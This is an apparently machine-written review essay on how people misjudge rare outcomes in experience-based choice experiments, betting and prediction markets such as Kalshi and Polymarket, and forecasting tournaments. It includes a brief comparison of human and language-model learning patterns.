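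People who control their own sampling sometimes see the rare outcome too often. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants with 10 or 20 draws from skewed distributions oversampled the rare outcomes, which distorted the averages they saw. Larger samples reduced the error.

Recency, the tendency to give recent results more weight than old ones, could make a small sample effectively smaller. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent. But when Wulff and colleagues pooled the data, this difference appeared only when people decided for themselves when to stop, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. One possible reason is that people stop once the latest draws have made them favour one option. The last draws would then agree with the choice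 even if people remembered every draw equally well.

### Overestimating a loss and accepting it anyway

Sampling error cannot explain misjudgment of rare outcomes when people get full feedback on a representative sequence. In the first experiment by Barron and Yechiam, 24 students chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 points. Both options lost an average of 3 points a round. Every student faced the same sequence, which contained exactly 15 big losses. After each choice, the screen showed the results of both options. From round 51, the students also estimated after each choice the chance that the big loss would come up next.

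The 24 students chose the risky button 74 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the time in the second half. Over those last 50 rounds, they put the chance of the big loss at 27 per cent on average, though they had seen it about 16 per cent of the time. At 27 per cent, the risky button would have lost an average of 5.4 points a round, so by their own estimates the sure loss of 3 was the better choice. Fifteen students overestimated the chance of the big loss but chose as if they underweighted it, and none showed the reverse pattern. Most participants in these experiments had taken a university course in probability or economics.

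Barron and Yechiam ran two further experiments to test whether the students simply preferred to gamble with losses, as people often do in described problems. In the first, the 400-round version with losses of 1 and 3 points, they added 4 points to every payoff for some of the students, which turned all the losses into gains. This made no significant difference. The second reversed the rare outcome, so that twenty students chose between a sure 2.7 points and a 15 per cent chance of 18 points. If they had simply liked gambling, they would have pressed the risky button here too, but they did so only 19 per cent of the time, even though they estimated the chance of the prize at 21 per cent. All 20 showed both errors.

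In the 400-round experiment, students who estimated a higher probability of the bad result chose the risky button less often, with a correlation of −0.48. However, the estimates did not predict the overall level of risk that people accepted.

Immediately after losing 20 points, students in the first experiment also chose more cautiously but thought another big loss less likely. They chose the risky button 56 per cent of the time instead of 77 per cent, and put the chance of another big loss at 18 per cent instead of 28. They had no reason to lower their estimates in this sequence, because a big loss followed 3 of the 15 big losses (20 per cent) and 12 of the 84 other rounds (14 per cent). Both reactions were weaker in the 400-round experiment. These reactions do not explain the main result, because even straight after a big loss most choices were risky and the average estimate was too high.

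Barron and Yechiam found a similar pair of reactions outside the laboratory. During 700 days of the second Palestinian intifada, suicide bombers struck in Israel on 71 days. Soon afterwards, 43 Israeli students rated how cautious they had been, and 42 others rated how likely an attack had seemed, both on a five-point scale. The first group reported having been more cautious on the day after a fatal attack than on the day after a quiet one (3.56 against 2.58), while the second group rated another attack as less likely (2.21 against 3.52). Over the 700 days, attacks were actually almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, though the difference was only marginally significant. The ratings relied on memory and came from two separate groups, so they are weaker evidence than the button presses.

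Barron and Yechiam suggest that estimates and choices come from different processes. Rare results stand out in memory, which raises the estimates, and random error can raise a low estimate further than it can lower it. On their account, choices depend on a few past results. The first experiment involved only 24 people, so it is worth repeating in other laboratories. The matching experiment in Barron and Ursino reports the same data and so adds no independent support.

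### How small samples produce underweighting

According to the small-sample account, before each choice a learner recalls a few past rounds at random and presses the button that paid more on average in those rounds. The learner may remember every round but bases each choice on only a few.

In the problem with the 20-point loss, a sample without a big loss gives the risky button an average of zero, which is better than −3. The learner presses it. If one big loss is in a sample of *k* rounds, the risky button's average is −20/*k*. For any *k* up to 6 that is worse than −3, and the learner chooses the sure loss. The learner therefore takes the risk only when all *k* rounds are free of big losses, which has a probability of

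0.85^*k*

| Rounds recalled | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices, per cent | 85 | 72 | 61 | 52 | 44 | 38 |

The students' rate of 74 per cent falls between the first two columns, much closer to the second. A sample of seven would fit about as well, so one choice rate in one problem is not enough to identify the sample size. Seven rounds with one big loss average −2.86, just better than −3, so a learner who samples seven rounds still takes the risk when one of them is a big loss, and takes it 72 per cent of the time overall.

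The other two experiments help narrow down the sample size. Their payoffs differ, but in both, the button with the higher average in the sample again changes when the rare outcome makes up 15 per cent of the sample, so the same arithmetic applies. In the 400-round experiment, students chose the risky button 80 per cent of the time, and no fixed sample larger than one produces a rate above 72 per cent. In the experiment with the rare prize, they chose it 19 per cent of the time, between the 15 per cent predicted by a sample of one and the 28 per cent predicted by a sample of two. If the account is right, many of these choices rested on a single remembered round.

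A newer experiment, which used different payoffs and didn't ask about probability, suggests slightly larger samples. In Horowitz and Plonsky's (2025) *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, 110 people recruited online each faced one of four problems for 100 rounds with full feedback. In one problem, a button paid 1 point 90 per cent of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, while the other always paid nothing. The risky button lost 0.1 points a round on average, but people chose it 71 per cent of the time. In the mirror-image problem, the risky button usually lost 1 point but occasionally paid 10. It gained 0.1 points a round on average, but people chose it 28 per cent of the time. A learner who recalled three rounds would have chosen the risky button 73 per cent of the time in the first problem and 27 per cent in the second.

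The small-sample account resembles an even simpler rule: choose the option that does better more often, regardless of the margin. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, found that this rule fits the Barron and Erev data well. In a problem where the rule predicts indifference, choices split 49 to 51. When the sample is a single round, the small-sample account and this rule predict the same majority choice.

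Underweighting rare outcomes did not lower the average payoff in the experiments by Barron and Yechiam, and it lowered the payoff by a fraction of a point per choice in those by Hertwig and colleagues and by Horowitz and Plonsky. These results show that feedback does not remove underweighting when the loss is trivial, but they are weaker evidence of what people would do if they had more to lose.

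### Random samples or recent ones

A learner could also underweight rare outcomes by relying on the latest results, since a rare outcome is seldom among them. Researchers have found the two explanations hard to separate and have argued over them using the same data.

*Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation* (Spektor and Wulff, 2021) reanalysed an experiment on taxes and recklessness by Yakobi, Cohen, Naveh and Erev. Participants chose repeatedly among three options and saw the results of all three. In one version, the safe option always paid 0.6 points. A moderately risky option paid 2 points minus a tax, with a 3 per cent chance of losing 20 points in an "accident". A third, untaxed option paid 1.5 points, with a 6 per cent chance of the same accident.

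With a tax of 0.8, the safe option has the highest average payoff, at 0.60 points, compared with about 0.56 for the taxed option and 0.21 for the untaxed one. But the untaxed option pays the most on 94 per cent of rounds, and the high tax drove many participants towards it. Anyone who moved from the safe option to the untaxed one gave up about two-thirds of the expected payment.

Yakobi and his co-authors explained this with random samples. The samples in their models were not small in absolute terms, at 24 to 47 rounds, but a random sample of 24 rounds still misses a 3 per cent accident about 48 per cent of the time. Spektor and Wulff proposed a learner that keeps only a running value *Q* for each option and updates it after every result *R*:

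*Q*(new) = (1 − α)*Q*(old) + α*R*

The learning rate α determines how quickly old results fade. With α at 0.1, a result ten rounds older than the latest still has 35 per cent of the latest result's weight, while with α at 0.9, a result two rounds older has 1 per cent. A learner of this kind needs much less memory than one who stores every round and samples from them.

Spektor and Wulff fitted the model to each of the 246 participants. About 64 per cent had a learning rate of 0.15 or less, so results from much earlier rounds still affected their choices. Another 32 per cent, whom Spektor and Wulff called myopic, had a rate of 0.85 or more and in effect used only the last round or two. The myopic participants became much more likely to choose the safe option straight after an accident, but the effect had gone by the following round. Under moderate and high taxes they averaged 3.08 accidents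 each, compared with 1.82 in the larger group. On this interpretation, a minority with very short memories accounts for much of the recklessness, and measures aimed at that minority could prevent many accidents.

Three of the four original experimenters replied in 2022. They changed Spektor and Wulff's model only in how the learner values an option, replacing the running average with the mean of a random sample of past rounds. They then fitted both versions to each person's choices at one or two tax levels and used them to predict that person's 100 choices at another. The version with random sampling predicted better for 157 of the 246 participants (64 per cent).

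The running-average model also exaggerated the influence of the latest result. Participants were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose an option if it had just paid best, while the model implied 41 points. The discrepancy arose partly because people often repeat their last choice whatever it paid. In simulations, this habit badly distorted the running-average model's estimates but hardly affected the sampling model's.

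This is good evidence against extreme recency as the general explanation, though random sampling was not the better predictor for 89 participants. The experimenters took their result only as evidence that random sampling is the better approximation, not as proof that people sample memories at random. The random-sampling assumption also fails in settings with an obvious pattern, where people soon learn to anticipate the next result.

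Choice rates alone are weak evidence about the process that produces them. Horowitz and Plonsky gave their problems to people and to two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the problem with the rare 10-point loss, the models chose the risky button between 74 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. Although these rates look like a stronger form of human underweighting, the models avoided the button on the round after a loss and then, one round later, chose it almost as if the loss had not happened. A rule of choosing whatever paid best on the previous round matched between 81 and 98 per cent of the models' choices in this problem, but only 67 per cent of the human ones.

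### Why people might use small samples

Participants do not know that the machine's odds are fixed, and many things in life follow patterns, so relying on a few past results may be reasonable even though it wastes information when the odds are fixed. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015) proposes that people look for past occasions that resemble the present one, and that the samples are small because few occasions are similar enough.

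Suppose a learner consults only past rounds that followed the same three results as the latest three. On a machine with a 15 per cent chance of a big loss, about 11 rounds in 100 follow a big loss and then two ordinary results, and only about 2 in 100 follow two big losses and then an ordinary result. These few rounds would be the most informative if the machine had a pattern. In simulations of many changing environments, the 2015 paper found that learners who used matching sequences did better than learners who used the most recent results. But when the odds are fixed, matching rounds are no more informative than any others, so the learner ignores most of the evidence.

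The account predicts an odd reaction to rare events, which the paper found in published data and called the wavy recency effect. People's choices are least sensitive to a rare event about three rounds after it, as if it were then unlikely to recur. Sensitivity then rises again and peaks about 12 to 15 rounds after the event. Horowitz and Plonsky found the low point at exactly three rounds in both of their problems with rare outcomes. A running average cannot produce this pattern, because in that model the influence of a result only declines. The pattern fits the finding by Szollosi and colleagues that most people in the button task seemed to be guessing when the next big loss was due.

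If people are searching for a pattern, more feedback gives them more material to search, and they may keep underweighting the rare outcome for as long as they think a pattern exists. A running tally might correct the error if they instead believed that the odds were fixed and merely had poor memories.

### When underweighting weakens or reverses

Outcomes that matter outside the laboratory are often extreme as well as rare, and people remember extremes well. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested whether being extreme offsets the effect of being rare. They analysed the choices of 241 students, who had full feedback and faced both gains and losses in the same session. Each rare outcome had a 10 per cent chance of occurring. In one group the rare outcome was zero, in the middle of the range, and in the other it was a gain or loss of 40 points,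 the best or worst result in the experiment.

When the rare outcome was the worse of the two, students chose the risky option 91 per cent of the time if that outcome was zero and 79 per cent if it was a loss of 40. When the rare outcome was the better one, they chose the risky option 7 per cent of the time if that outcome was zero and 24 per cent if it was a gain of 40. Making the rare outcome extreme therefore reduced underweighting by between 12 and 18 points, but most of it remained. A small-sample model reproduced the difference once Mason and colleagues made extreme results slightly more likely to enter the sample. The students could lose only points, so the experiment does not show how much memories of a real disaster would reduce underweighting.

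Underweighting also depends on which option usually does better. *On the Impact of Experience on Probability Weighting in Decisions Under Risk* (2019) reports a preregistered experiment with 60 problems. A typical problem offered a choice between a sure 59 points and a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of paying 60 points and a 2 per cent chance of paying 10. The experimenters subtracted a random amount of up to 8 points from each option and varied how the two amounts were related. In one condition, the gamble still came out ahead on most rounds, and people came to prefer it with experience. In the other, the safe option usually came out ahead, and feedback made people more cautious, as if they gave the rare low payoff extra weight.

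The chance of the disaster was the same in both conditions, so prospect theory and similar models, which value each option separately, have difficulty explaining the result. A learner who compares the two options over a few past rounds would behave this way. For safety, how often the reckless option does better matters more than the size of the average gap, because the option is especially tempting when it is slightly better nearly all the time. Changing the ordinary payoffs may therefore discourage it more than another reminder of the rare disaster.

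Choices based on experience can differ from choices based on description even when no outcome is rare. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) gave people gambles with two equally likely outcomes. When people learned the payoffs from experience, they took more risks with gains than with losses, the reverse of the usual pattern for described gambles. Some of what researchers attribute to rarity may therefore come from other effects of experience, such as better memory for the largest and smallest payoffs.

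Newer work has also found learners who overreact to rare results. *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias* describes a task in which rare rewards influenced later choices more than physically identical common ones did. Repeating the choice that had earned a rare reward was a poor strategy, and an ideal learner would have responded more to the common rewards. The effect appeared early in learning and only after rewarded trials, so a surprising success can attract a learner to an option even where a surprising failure has no comparable effect.

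## Evidence from betting and prediction markets

In the button experiments, underweighting rare outcomes cost people little or nothing. Betting is a harder test because people stake their own money, usually learn the result within minutes or days, and can then bet again. Economists have collected the results of millions of bets and found that bettors tend to pay too much for rare outcomes, the opposite of the error in the laboratory.

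### From a price to a probability

Bookmakers and racetracks quote odds. At odds of 9/1, a winning bet of $1 earns a profit of $9 and the bettor gets the stake back, so the bettor breaks even if the horse wins one race in ten. In general, odds of *O*/1 imply a break-even probability of

1/(*O* + 1)

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price is the break-even probability, so people who buy contracts at 5 cents break even if 5 per cent of them pay out.

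Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 5 cents, and the event happens 3 per cent of the time. Buyers pay 5 cents for a contract worth 3 cents on average, so their average return is 3/5 − 1, or −40 per cent. People who bet against the event pay 95 cents for a contract worth 97 cents on average, a return of about 2 per cent. The returns differ so much in size because the same two-cent error is a much larger share of the buyers' 5-cent stake.

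The favourite-longshot bias is the pattern in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less per unit staked than bets on likely ones. Mistaken beliefs are only one possible cause. Racetracks keep a share of all stakes, so the average bet loses money whether or not the bias exists. If bets on every horse returned −18 per cent, bettors would lose steadily but there would be no bias.

### Half a century of racing records

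R. M. Griffith described the pattern in American horse racing in 1949. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that Mukhtar Ali published an analysis of more than 20,000 races in 1977 and found that bettors overestimated low chances of winning and underestimated high ones. Richard Thaler and William Ziemba surveyed the evidence in 1988 and suggested that bets on extreme favourites might make a profit.

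*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) is the largest study of racing. It uses the official record of all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001, of which 5.6 million had usable data. Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5 per cent, betting at random lost 23 per cent, and betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61 per cent. If that last figure holds at exactly 100/1, such a horse wins about once in 260 races, but a bettor needs it to win once in 101 to break even.

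Returns in Australia and Britain followed much the same curve, even though British bookmakers set their own odds and American tracks calculate theirs from the bets. The curve had also changed little since Griffith's study. The larger sample did not support two other claims. Bets on extreme favourites made no profit in any of the data sets, and bettors did not turn significantly more to longshots in the last race of the day, which they might do to win back their losses.

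### Misjudged chances or a taste for long odds

These returns have two possible explanations. The first is that bettors know each horse's true chance of winning and like risk enough to accept a poor return on a longshot. The second is that bettors are indifferent to risk but treat a tiny chance as if it were larger. Snowberg and Wolfers showed that either explanation can reproduce the returns on simple bets perfectly, so those returns cannot show which one is right.

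They therefore turned to combination bets such as the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. If horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1, a bettor who accepts the probabilities implied by these odds gives A a 20 per cent chance of winning and B 10 per cent. If A wins, a standard formula puts B's chance of coming second at its share of the remaining probability, 10/(100 − 20), or 12.5 per cent. The perceived probability of A winning with B second is therefore 0.20 × 0.125 = 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to odds of 39/1. For B to win with A second, the same method gives 44/1. Both figures match the average odds in the racing data.

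A bettor who likes risk should instead treat an exacta at 39/1 like any other longshot, so it should return as little on average as a bet on a single horse at 39/1, even though neither A nor B is an outsider. Snowberg and Wolfers compared both accounts' predictions with actual payouts on exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order).

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, taste for risk | Average error, misjudged chances | Bets for which misjudged chances predicted better |
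|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34 per cent | 28 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39 per cent | 36 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100 per cent | 57 per cent | 71 per cent |

Misjudged chances explained the data better than love of risk in each comparison, including when Snowberg and Wolfers replaced the standard formula with estimates from the data. But the better explanation's predictions were still off by 28 per cent or more on average. Strictly, the test supports theories in which the distortion applies to each horse separately over theories in which bettors judge the whole combination as one gamble. It would therefore class a bettor who misjudges probabilities but treats an exacta as a single gamble as risk-loving. Snowberg and Wolfers also acknowledge that the distorted weights could reflect a preference for certain kinds of gamble rather than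 mistaken beliefs.

### Cheap contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets extend the evidence to elections, weather, inflation and film awards. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied Kalshi, a licensed American exchange, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They collected 313,972 contract prices covering 12,403 separate events. The prices include both sides of every trade and up to eleven daily prices for the same contract, so there are fewer independent observations than prices.

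Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60 per cent on average. The losses shrank as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Kalshi also records which trader in each transaction was the "Maker", who posted a price and waited for someone to accept it, and which was the "Taker", who accepted it. Makers lost 9.6 per cent on the average contract and Takers 31.5 per cent. Both lost money on cheap contracts, so waiting for someone to accept a price reduced the bias but did not remove it.

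Both groups lost on average, even though one trader's loss is the other's gain before fees, because these averages give every contract's percentage return equal weight. When an event fails to happen, the buyer of a 5-cent contract loses 100 per cent and the buyer on the other side gains only about 5 per cent, though the same 5 cents changed hands. The averages therefore describe what happens to a typical cheap contract better than they describe how much money people lost.

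The averaging method matters even more on Polymarket, another large exchange. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Longshots, meaning purchases below 10 cents, lost 19 per cent of the money spent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 47 per cent to a gain of 8 per cent. With equal weight for each contract, the loss was 6 per cent and clearly different from zero. With equal weight for each event, such as an election with a separate contract for every candidate, longshots gained 4 per cent, so the typical event showed no such bias. Longshot returns were worse in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money.

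Some Yes contracts on Kalshi are overpriced whether or not the event is rare. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and separated contracts about one company or person from contracts about broad quantities such as share indices. In the company and personal markets, Yes contracts were overpriced at every price level, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Those priced at 40 to 49 cents paid out only 37 per cent of the time. In the broad markets, the average gap was 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary favourite-longshot bias would leave high-priced Yes contracts underpriced, so people in the company and personal markets seem to overestimate how likely the event in question is, even when it is not rare.

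### Markets without the bias

Snowberg and Wolfers report that studies of more than 5,000 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan found no favourite-longshot bias. A study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, also found none. On Polymarket, longshots in sport earned slightly positive returns, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish a reverse bias. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that researchers have documented a reverse bias in American baseball and ice hockey, and that the direction of the bias depends on whether the favourite's chance of winning is above or below one half.

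Team sports provide little evidence about rare outcomes, because the weaker side in a baseball match has a far better chance of winning than a horse at 100/1. The racetracks in Hong Kong and Japan are stronger counterexamples. If people simply could not learn about small probabilities, the bias should appear at every racetrack with enough longshots.

### Explanations that need no failure to learn

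Someone who bets $2 on a 100/1 outsider can expect to lose about $1.20, and may think the excitement is worth the price. Thaler and Ziemba suggested that winners at long odds also enjoy bragging rights. The combination bets are evidence against this explanation if the pleasure depends on the size of the payout, but weaker evidence if it comes from backing a horse that is an outsider.

Bookmakers have a reason to offer poor odds on longshots. If an insider knows that a 50/1 horse will win, every dollar the insider bets costs the bookmaker $50, while the same knowledge about an even-money favourite costs $1. In the early 1990s Hyun Song Shin showed that a bookmaker who cannot identify insiders should shade the odds, and that a favourite-longshot bias follows even if ordinary bettors judge every chance correctly. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that this explanation requires a bookmaker with the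 power to set prices. American racetracks have no such bookmaker, since the bets themselves determine the odds, yet the bias is just as strong there.

Private information can produce a bias even without a bookmaker. In a model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, each bettor knows something about the race, so heavy betting on a horse is stronger evidence when it comes from many people than from a few. Racetrack odds reflect only the share of money on each horse, regardless of how many people bet it. With a large crowd, favourites therefore win more often than the odds imply, and outsiders less often. In line with this, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the largest longshot losses on Polymarket, 29 per cent, were in the contracts with the most previous trading. But on Kalshi, the bias appeared at every level of trading volume and did not grow with it.

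Fees explain little of the loss on longshots. In the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, a Taker who bought a contract at *P* dollars also paid a fee of 0.07*P*(1 − *P*). At 5 cents, the fee is a third of a cent, or nearly 7 per cent of the price. The same fee on a 95-cent contract is about 0.35 per cent of the price. This tilts returns against longshots, but only by a few percentage points out of more than sixty, and Makers paid no fee. The minimum price matters more for the rarest events. Kalshi trades in whole cents, so a contract on an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs at least ten times what it is worth. This could account for much of the loss at 1 or 2 cents, but it cannot explain why Takers also tended to lose on contracts between 11 and 20 cents.

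Disagreement among traders could also push the price of an unlikely event above its true probability, even when their average belief is correct. In a hypothetical market, people stake all their money on whichever side looks better to them. Those with 5 per cent of the money think an event has a 10 per cent chance, and the rest think it has a 1.6 per cent chance, so the average belief, weighted by money, is 2 per cent. But at a price of 2 cents the optimists would want far more contracts than the others could supply, and the market clears only at 5 cents. If the true probability is 2 per cent, buyers at that price lose 60 per cent of their money on average. The economist Charles Manski showed that in markets of this kind a price *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², or between 0.25 and 9.75 per cent for a 5-cent contract.

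Bürgi and colleagues tested disagreement against misjudgment in a model of Kalshi. Traders' beliefs vary around an average of

*p* + β(0.5 − *p*)

where *p* is the true probability and β measures how far the average belief shifts towards one half. With β at zero, people disagree but are right on average, and the model then predicts that Makers earn their best returns on cheap contracts, the reverse of what happened. A good fit required a β between 0.06 and 0.12. At 0.09, the average trader thinks that a 5 per cent event has a 9 per cent chance.

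This is some of the best evidence that misjudgment contributes to the bias, but it is weakest for very rare events. In the model, traders' beliefs vary equally at all probabilities, with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. For an event with a true probability of 1 per cent, nearly a third of traders would believe the probability is below zero. Bürgi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because those traders act like other pessimists. But a model with less disagreement about rare events might need a different β.

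### Whether bettors improve with experience

Even if bettors misjudge longshots, testing whether they fail to learn requires records of individual bettors, because the people whose bets set the prices change over time. Feess, Mueller and Schumacher (2014), in *The favorite-longshot bias, bet sizes, and the impact of experience*, used data from New Zealand that linked each sports bet to a person. They divided the data into ten equal groups by experience. Each more experienced group bet at shorter odds and earned better returns than the one before, and returns rose with experience even after allowing for the odds. The steady rise suggests that the improvement was not confined to a few professionals.

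Differences between novice and veteran bettors can reflect who quits as well as what people learn. If people who waste money on longshots tend to give up, the remaining bettors will show better judgment on average, even if nobody's judgment has improved.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found longshot losses among Polymarket accounts at every level of experience. Each month, they also identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest tendency to buy longshots. Of those they could classify again six months later, 30 per cent were still in the top tenth, three times the rate expected by chance. These habitual buyers lost 22 per cent on their longshots in the following month, about the same as the 20 per cent everyone else lost. Practice had not made them better at choosing longshots, though an account's history is an imperfect measure of experience because one person can hold several accounts.

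Bettors can learn little from their own results about whether the odds on longshots are fair. Suppose that a 100/1 horse wins once in 260 races. Someone who backs 100 such horses has a 68 per cent chance of never winning. If the odds were fair, the chance would still be 37 per cent. A hundred losses in a row are therefore less than twice as likely at the true rate as at the fair one, so the bettor has lost a lot of money and gained only weak evidence that the odds are unfair. The racing industry's records of 5.6 million starts contain ample evidence, but few bettors have access to that much data.

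Bettors may also overestimate longshots because they discount some of their losses. Snowberg and Wolfers cite two studies proposing that people dismiss a constant share of their losing bets as untypical, perhaps because the ground was wet or the jockey made a mistake. If a bettor ignores one loss in ten, a horse that wins half its races seems to win 53 per cent of them, a relative increase of about 5 per cent. A horse that wins one race in 100 seems to win 1.11 per cent, an increase of 11 per cent. The longshot's apparent chance rises proportionally more because it loses more often. Further betting will not correct the error if the bettor keeps dismissing losses in the same way.

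Bettors may also lose too little on longshots to notice the error. In the trades that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed, Polymarket users spent $274 million on longshots, about 1 per cent of all the money spent. At the average loss the researchers estimated, that is a loss of $53 million, or about $26 for each of the two million accounts in the sample. Losses are easier to see in total. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimated that Takers had lost $583.5 million on all Kalshi contracts by May 2026. The institute campaigns for regulation and counts every Taker as an ordinary user, so the figure is rough. It is less than 2 per cent of the money traded.

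### Why money corrects the error slowly

A market could become accurate without anyone learning, if people with poor judgment lost their money to people with better judgment. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed this process. In a simple version of their model, two bettors repeatedly divide all their wealth between bets for and against an event, in proportion to the probabilities they believe. One correctly believes the event's probability is *p*, and the other believes it is *q*. The ratio of the mistaken bettor's wealth to the accurate one's is multiplied by *q*/*p* each time the event occurs and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) each time it doesn't. The market price cancels out because it affects both bettors equally.

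The logarithm of the mistaken bettor's relative wealth therefore falls on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*(*p*‖*q*), the same quantity that measures how fast evidence accumulates. The number of bets it takes to halve that relative wealth is about

ln 2/*D*(*p*‖*q*)

Suppose two bettors each divide their money according to their beliefs, and one is accurate while the other believes 2 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent. The mistaken bettor will typically take about 220 bets (0.693/0.00312) to lose half their wealth relative to the accurate one. If the belief is 0.02 per cent and the truth is 0.01 per cent, it takes about 22,600 bets, or 62 years at one bet a day. Luck can make the delay longer, since after 220 bets at the higher probabilities there is still an 18 per cent chance that four or more events have occurred and the mistaken bettor has gained on the accurate one.

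Real markets are slower still, since the model assumes that both bettors stake all their money, including past winnings, on every bet, pay no fees and have no other income. It also assumes a fixed probability, independent events and beliefs that never change. On Kalshi, the median trade that Bürgi and colleagues recorded was $35, so most losers can replace what they lose from their wages. New bettors also keep arriving with new money. According to the Roosevelt Institute, monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $1.8 billion to $24.2 billion in the year to April 2026.

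Skilled investors could correct the error faster by betting against it, but they have less to gain than the longshot losses suggest. At American racetracks, the track's cut is larger than the error on favourites, so a bettor who knows about the bias and backs only favourites still loses 5.5 per cent. On Kalshi, Makers earned 2.6 per cent on contracts costing 50 cents or more, but the standard deviation of that return was 33 per cent. A trader would therefore need about 640 independent contracts before the expected profit reached twice its standard error. The sums on offer are also small. When Bürgi and colleagues looked at a contract on the inflation rate, only $33.60 worth was available at the best price.

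Selling overpriced Yes contracts looks like a better opportunity. In the company and personal markets that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, Makers earned $9.9 million by selling Yes to Takers, compared with $4.6 million on all their trades combined. But a trader who only sells Yes will sometimes sell to people who already know the event will happen. In the fifth of markets where this strategy did worst, every contract settled Yes. The trader can lose most of a dollar on a contract sold for a few cents, and once the price reflects the news, it is too late to exit cheaply.

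Bartlett and O'Hara also argue that the misjudgment deepened as Kalshi grew. They compared how often Takers lost with how often they would have lost if their choice of side had been unrelated to the outcome. The difference was near zero until late 2024 and reached 10 to 18 percentage points by early 2026. However, this measure also rises when Takers buy more longshots at fair prices, because longshots usually lose. Makers' average profit stayed between one and three cents per contract throughout, which suggests that the error persisted but did not grow. Bürgi and colleagues found some sign of a weaker bias in the first months of 2025, in a different mix of markets.

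### How bettors can overpay for what students ignore

Much like a student who pressed the risky button, the buyer of a 95-cent contract makes a small gain nearly every time and, rarely, a much larger loss. On Kalshi, 95-cent contracts are slightly too cheap, whereas they would be too expensive if bettors underweighted the rare loss as the students did.

The difference probably lies in how people learn about the gamble. The students pressing buttons knew of the rare outcome only from the rounds in which it occurred. A bettor sees the outsider's name and the possible prize on the odds board before the race starts, and people who read a description of a long shot are much more willing to choose it than people who learn about it by sampling. Each race is also a new gamble with different horses, so a bettor can build up a record of results at 100/1 only by thinking to group all such horses together,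 whereas a student sees repeated results from the same button. Racecourses have good reason to publicise a 100/1 winner but not the hundreds of losers at the same odds, so the results that casual bettors hear about may exaggerate how often outsiders win.

Betting is also voluntary, whereas everyone in a laboratory experiment has to choose. Even among participants who learned by sampling, a minority chose the long shot. At a racetrack, a similar minority could push up the price of outsiders while everyone else ignored those horses, and the track's cut leaves other bettors little reason to bring the price back down by backing other horses.

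## Evidence from forecasting tournaments

If outcome feedback corrects misjudgment anywhere, it should do so in forecasting tournaments. Contestants state a probability for each question, and the organisers score every forecast by the same rule and report the results regularly. Bettors rarely state a probability, and few can look back over a scored record of their judgments. The best-known tournaments did produce well-calibrated forecasters, but on questions that their sponsor had chosen because the answers were uncertain.

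### The US intelligence tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, sponsored forecasting tournaments on world events. Five research groups recruited volunteers and submitted daily probabilities on questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA graded the forecasts with the Brier score. After two years one group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

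*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the project, in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. The project assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some of them an hour of training. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to beware of overconfidence. Everyone could see their Brier scores and a leaderboard, which the project updated whenever a question closed.

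Moore and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each forecaster's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred. On average, people were 65.4 per cent sure and were right 63.3 per cent of the time. Among people working alone, overconfidence was 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 with it. Among people in teams, it was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it. A review of earlier studies had found average overconfidence of 9 points.

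The effect of the feedback is harder to determine because everyone received it. Calibration was good from the start, and people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback helped the training to last, since the benefit of training had not faded many months later, but they could not test this in their experiment.

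Each year the project also put its best performers in elite teams of "superforecasters". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that, over four years, the project's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its competitors. The competitors included an official control group and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

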